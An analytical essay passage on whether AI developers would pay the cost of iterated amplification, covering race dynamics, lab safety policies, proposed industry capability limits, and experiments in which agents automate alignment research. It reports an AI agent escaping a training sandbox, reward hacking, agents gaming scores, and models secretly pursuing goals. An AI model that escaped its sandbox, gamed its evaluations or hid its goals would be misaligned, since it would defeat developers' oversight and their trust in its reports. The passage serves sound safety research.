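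In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time after an AI agent broke out of a training sandbox, the closed environment in which it was meant to work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said the pause came at a real competitive cost. So a company will sometimes give up time without a law or agreement forcing it to. But OpenAI paused after something had visibly gone wrong, and it could end the pause when it chose. Amplification would be a permanent expense, mainly to prevent failures that nobody has seen yet.

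Competition has also shaped companies' safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that relaxing the rules won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped that unilateral promise in February 2026, and its chief science officer said such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

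These clauses are close to what the race model predicts, since they make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do. This dependence would be awkward for amplification. A developer can drop a safeguard on a finished model within days, but if it drops amplification in the middle of a training run, it has to decide what to do with a model that has learned partly from an overseer and partly from something else.

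Anthropic's record before that revision was mixed too. TIME's *Dario Amodei*, a profile of the company's chief executive, credits Anthropic with being the first lab to commit to having safety measures that match a new model's risks before training it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar policies. Amodei told the magazine that Anthropic had tried to make its commitment to safety an advantage. But some people had believed that the company would also avoid pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online discussion of that model's release, a commenter reported asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. According to the commenter, Anthropic said it did not, and that it thought Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out.

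Some safety measures reduce a model's usefulness so little that developers can adopt them without much thought. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%. Few paying customers need that ability. The overhead of amplification would be harder to confine to one ability, because it applies to everything X learns.

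Developers could also choose to use more computation to make a model easier to monitor. Many companies try to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. In work published in December 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and that the smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation per answer, and the researchers called this difference the monitorability tax. The choice resembles the one between an amplified system and a fast model, but it is simpler because the developer only has to change a setting and a model size. The researchers presented the extra computation as an option and did not commit to using it.

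Customers' behaviour supports Leike's side. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because these are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The chairs called this a security risk, and the companies had presumably heard such warnings before. This suggests that a safer American model could lose customers if it costs much more, though it doesn't show how many would leave over a 10% difference.

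These cases are few, and several come from the companies' own accounts. Developers seem fairly willing to accept a sacrifice that is temporary or limited to a narrow ability, but much less willing to make an open-ended commitment while rivals make none.

### Safety methods that make the product better

Alignment can improve a model's performance, though the argument so far assumes that it always has a downside. InstructGPT had a negative performance tax. Leike thought most of OpenAI's customers would prefer it to a pretrained model of similar size, even if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computation on the pretrained model's answers. Training on human feedback lowered some scores on question answering and translation, but OpenAI mostly removed those losses by mixing in ordinary pretraining data.

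The costs were also modest and fell over time. Leike wrote that most of the development cost didn't depend on model size, so aligning a model ten times as large would have taken about the same effort. Getting from GPT-3 to a finished assistant took about nine months, and later models took about three, because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

An alignment method can spread without any agreement between developers. Christiano, Leike and their colleagues published their work on learning from human preferences in 2017. About five years later, a participant in an online discussion complained that very few leading AI systems used the method. The same person thought it reasonably likely that companies would never build iterated amplification or debate, even if these could have prevented a catastrophe, because the engineering was too hard. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with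 human feedback, in November 2022. Soon after ChatGPT became popular, training on human feedback became standard among companies that sell chatbots.

Leike also warned that the existing training process will no longer be enough once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. Developers will then need AI to help with evaluation, as in amplification. If that help makes the model better at work customers care about, developers will pay for it themselves.

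Parts of iterated amplification already fit this description, and developers have adopted several of them for ordinary commercial reasons:

| Part of the scheme | Why a developer might want it anyway | Current use |
|---|---|---|
| Models that help judge a model's work | Gives a training signal for work that no program can mark | Rubric-based training, and DeepSeek's judge of mathematical proofs |
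| Distillation from a slower system | Gives users more ability at the same running cost | Qwen3 and several other models |
| Splitting a task among copies | Better results on tasks that divide easily | Anthropic's research tool |
| A human who chooses the subquestions and weighs the replies | Little, once a model can predict what the human would do | Mostly experiments |
| Leaving outcomes out of the reward | Less cheating that would annoy customers | Experiments such as MONA |
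| Showing the overseer only small pieces | None | None known |

The parts near the top make models more capable, while the safety argument depends mostly on the parts near the bottom. A developer who cares only about the product can use the first three and add rewards for results wherever results are available. The finished system would look much like iterated amplification, but its learned goals would no longer come only from a human's judgement. Commercial pressure could therefore spread the scheme's techniques without the protection they were meant to provide.

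The tax in the fifth row, for leaving outcomes out of some rewards, could be positive or negative. In Google DeepMind's coding experiment, MONA produced worse scores but better programs than ordinary reinforcement learning. A company would have reason to want that if its customers complained about programs that pass their own tests and then fail. If cheating becomes expensive enough, the tax could be negative here as well. But the company would only need to remove the cheating its customers notice, and Christiano worries about cheating that they miss.

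No frontier developer is publicly known to train its models with the full iterated amplification scheme. Google DeepMind has written that it won't rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems and will use AI to help oversee AI. This plan covers the amplification step but doesn't commit the company to the rest of the scheme.

In April 2025, however, the start-up Deep Cogito released a family of open models that it marketed as trained with "iterated distillation and amplification". The company describes amplification as using more computation to get better answers from the model, and distillation as training the model to give those answers directly. AlphaZero used the same loop. The description doesn't include a human who splits questions and combines the replies, so the models' scores are little evidence of whether Christiano's version is competitive. The models do fit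 the pattern in the table, since the company kept the parts that add ability.

### Common limits

If the remaining parts of amplification have a positive tax, developers could still pay it if their rivals had to pay too. AI companies have asked for shared rules. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), the company's leaders wrote that the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, but that they didn't yet know how to design it. Amodei went further in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the US government to require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

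In the race model, a legal requirement solves the problem for every company it covers, because none of them falls behind by obeying. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. That accusation has some force for amplification too, because a large company can bear the fixed cost of hiring overseers and adapting the method more easily than a small one.

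In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He wanted to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a pretrained model predicts text. Developers would promise not to pass a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, called on all frontier labs to agree on such limits and to loosen them as safety methods improve. According to Constantin, their reason was that careful labs would otherwise be left behind.

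This could give developers more reason to pay for iterated amplification. In an open race, a developer that spends money on oversight competes with rivals that spend the same money on ability. Under a limit that moves only when people can monitor the models, a developer that could oversee its models well would help everyone reach the next stage, and one that couldn't would have to wait. But Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

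Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity scores and wrote that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them to its own disadvantage. In the race model, information of this kind usually makes everyone less careful. The scores also showed rivals an alarming acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. If a training method delays a developer by two months, the developer now misses more progress than a year used to bring. But nobody can enforce a limit without knowing where each company stands, so any agreement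 has to accept that companies will share this kind of information, even though it can make them less careful.

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve, offered to work on shared measures and wrote that labs must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He also explained that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it measures only the pretrained model, not the effects of reinforcement learning. As Lorica summarises the argument, labs under such a limit would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, despite its alignment problems, and could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

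Kaplan's objection is particularly serious for iterated amplification. A limit on pretraining would push developers towards training on outcomes, the main alternative to amplification. It would also increase the share of computation that goes to reinforcement learning, where an amplified grader adds most of its expense. A developer could put all its effort into training on outcomes and stay within the limit, while a competitor that used amplification would spend more on training and get no credit for it under the limit.

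In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) studied a simple perplexity limit, under which labs stop training models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They thought it would be good, but less good than other ways to slow down. They worry, among other things, that developers can game the measure. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score badly, because it would be wrong every time that letter came up. They would include perplexity as one part of a larger set of rules.

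Anthropic has also published figures on how it allocates its computing power and how well it oversees its AI agents. It says it would expect these numbers to change if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It didn't say by how much, but this is an admission that competition affects what it spends now. If outsiders checked such figures at every lab, an agreement could set a minimum for oversight directly, which would be more useful for amplification than a limit on perplexity.

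The agreements that companies have signed require much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A developer that trained with amplification would still have to compete with those that did not sign, and the Paris Call would not require even its signatories to bear any of the extra cost.

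## Where a slower or dearer system would still be worth having

If a model trained with iterated amplification is too expensive to compete with rival models, its developer can still use it internally. The most important use researchers have in mind is alignment research.

### Research that nobody has to sell

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats AI used for alignment research separately from AI sold on the market, where Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Everyone benefits if one developer learns how to align its models, so he wants developers to share alignment research freely. An AI that does this research can be more expensive than another company's, as long as it does the work at a price somebody can pay.

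He considers two cases. In one, each new generation of models needs a fixed amount of alignment work. If the computation for that work costs 1% as much as developing the new model, a tax of 1,000% makes it eleven times as expensive, which brings it to only 11%. The result depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Cost of the research before the tax, relative to developing the model | After a 100% tax | After a 1,000% tax | After a 10,000% tax |
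|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 101% |
| 10% | 20% | 110% | 1,010% |

Leike thought a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. A hundredfold tax on research that starts at 1% of the model's cost roughly doubles the total, so it is easy to accept only if the research starts closer to 0.1%.

In Leike's other case, researchers need to find a single solution that works for every later model. The tax then matters only if it pushes the total cost above what people could raise in time. A project that costs $1 billion before a 1,000% tax costs $11 billion after it. People could afford that if they could raise $50 billion, but not if they could raise only $5 billion.

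Leike attached two conditions. The first is that the next generation's performance tax must not be much higher than the current one's, or the taxes will compound. If the extra cost tripled with each generation, research that came to 11% of one model's development cost would come to 31% for the next model, then 91% and 271% for the two after that.

Whether a slower system built by iterated amplification would still be worth having depends on distillation. If the trained model X learns to do the research directly, the next generation of amplification can call a fast model and needs no more calls than before. If X doesn't learn it, the developer has to keep running the slow system, and each generation's overseer consults the slow system of the generation before. With ten calls at each level, an answer then takes 10 calls in the first generation, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third.

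The second condition concerns time. If alignment research can't keep up with capabilities, developers will have to slow down or pause, which Leike expected to be a very difficult coordination problem. Extra chips can shorten some of the delay, but they can't remove the need to run some rounds one after another.

### Agents that fix measurable failures

Leike's argument assumes that AI can do useful alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this at Anthropic in August. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, one at a time, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), deception, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training).

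Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

1. The agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, then chose a method.
2. It described the method in a short paper before seeing any result. A monitor checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned test data and answers copied from a stronger model.
3. It trained a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
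4. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agent posted the score where the others could see it.

The score was the share of the gap that training closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that improved from 60% to 80% had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five public tests, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, school maths or instruction-following.

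In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking). For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model calls, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so part of it was probably luck.

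A smaller test comes closer to Leike's plan, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5's best set of 2,400 training examples brought the model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures.

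The fixes may have reduced performance. The study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that instruction-following got worse in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check would usually miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But a fall in all ten runs is unlikely to be pure chance, and a loss that size could matter to customers. The revised paper says the methods "largely" preserve capability.

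### The research that nobody can score

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests could measure success. They warned that their results might not carry over to research that is hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, or scalable oversight, the field that includes iterated amplification.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier Anthropic project that turned an oversight problem into a task that could be scored. Agents had to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Nine agents recovered 97% of the performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods, the best of which recovered 23%.

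Wen and colleagues held the correct labels and scored every submission against them. On maths problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the oversight problem. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it brought no clear improvement.

Research whose results can be scored therefore doesn't need amplification, because ordinary agents already do it at low cost. The case for a slower or more expensive system rests on the remaining research, where a rival has no reliable training signal either. The extra expense would probably be acceptable there. An agent that costs $4 an hour could become 37 times as expensive before it cost as much as one of the human researchers, excluding the chips that both would need for experiments. It is harder to know whether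 an amplified system's conclusions would be right.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) is about tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The main example is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing goals of its own. A developer needs only a few such assessments for each model, so it could use even a very slow system to write them.

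The evidence is hard to combine because it overlaps. Suppose ten experiments each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong in a way that hides the danger from every experiment, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 10%. Someone has to judge how much the experiments depend on the same assumptions, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods, including iterated amplification, have no good way of combining such evidence.

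Amplification could make this worse, because copies of X have the same weights and tend to make the same mistakes. If five copies tell H that the experiments are sound, H may have little more evidence than if one copy had said so. The pieces also need judgement. H might ask how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one, and experts would disagree about that too. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting the task is useful if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that holds for alignment research.

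An amplified system would thus be most affordable on the tasks where its judgement is least tested. Time is also a problem. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only when an agent has worked for days. In their experiments, each of the five agents tried about 30 methods per failure. If testing a method took three days instead of about an hour, 30 tests in a row would take 90 days. Running more agents in parallel would shorten this, but each agent would have fewer results from the others to learn from. In a single trial on sycophancy, agents that couldn't see one another's results closed 17.1% of the gap, compared with 23.3% for agents that could.

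### Which kind of competitiveness counts

The room for a costly system also depends on how advanced AI arrives. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo sketches three scenarios, each of which rewards something different:

| Scenario | What mostly decides the outcome |
|---|---|
| One project's AI suddenly improves itself far beyond all others | Date |
| AI agents gradually take over the economy over several decades | Cost and performance |
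| A few powerful factions scheme against one another for almost a decade | Performance |

He rated iterated amplification as fairly strong on date and weaker on cost and performance, so it does best in the sudden takeoff. He thought it was already good enough to start such a takeoff, after which further ability wouldn't matter. Cost wouldn't matter much either, because the first project able to start one could attract huge investment, perhaps by being nationalised, and spend some of it on the extra cost of alignment.

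The weak point is his assumption that amplification can reach the threshold about as soon as its rivals do. The models that now do much of the work of AI research have been trained heavily on results. If a purely amplified model needed another year to become as good at that work, its weaker performance would delay the project, and rivals would reach the threshold first.

In the gradual takeover scenario, the most popular systems shape the future, and an expensive one is unlikely to be widely used unless common rules or customers' preferences protect it. As Leike suggests, its builders could still use it for alignment research and share what they learn, which would help even if nobody bought the system.

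Cost matters little in the conflict between factions, where the side with the most far-sighted advice can beat a richer one. A government that asks its AI adviser a few hundred important questions a year could run the whole amplified system for each one and avoid any loss from distillation. But a rival can also spend heavily on each answer, and its adviser may use patterns that no subquestion would reveal. Kokotajlo's low rating for performance is therefore most damaging in this scenario.

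Kokotajlo thought people should perhaps hope for a moderate race over how early systems are built, because plenty of time lets designs that sacrifice what people value for small gains in cost or performance win, and almost no time leaves nobody able to align their systems.

### Spending a lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can pay with time, so the size of real leads matters.

Epoch AI measured how long each top-scoring model stayed ahead on its index of capabilities. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The 17 leaders that followed, up to June 2026, held first place for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of those leads was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

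A developer's lead can last longer than a single model's, because a company sometimes replaces its own leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so the company stayed in front for more than six months. But the lead can also be very small. In June 2026, 47 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of it on the index, well inside the margin of error. These figures count only released models, so a company with a much stronger unreleased model could have a larger lead.

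Leading developers are further ahead of those that publish their weights. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which developers can't train for.

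If a new model takes six months to develop, a 10% delay from amplification adds 18 days, which fits within a seven-week lead. If every later model also takes 18 days longer, the lead is gone after three models. A four-month lead would last for six models. A developer that is level with its closest rival would fall behind with any delay, unless the rival slowed down too.

The leader could instead spend the seven weeks on a single pause for alignment research. This would free the chips that would have trained its next model, and seven weeks is about 27% of the six months. If the research normally uses 1% as much compute as developing a model, those chips could run a system that needs 27 times as much compute. But the research would run out of time before it ran out of compute. Thirty three-day tests, run one after another, would take almost twice as long as the pause.
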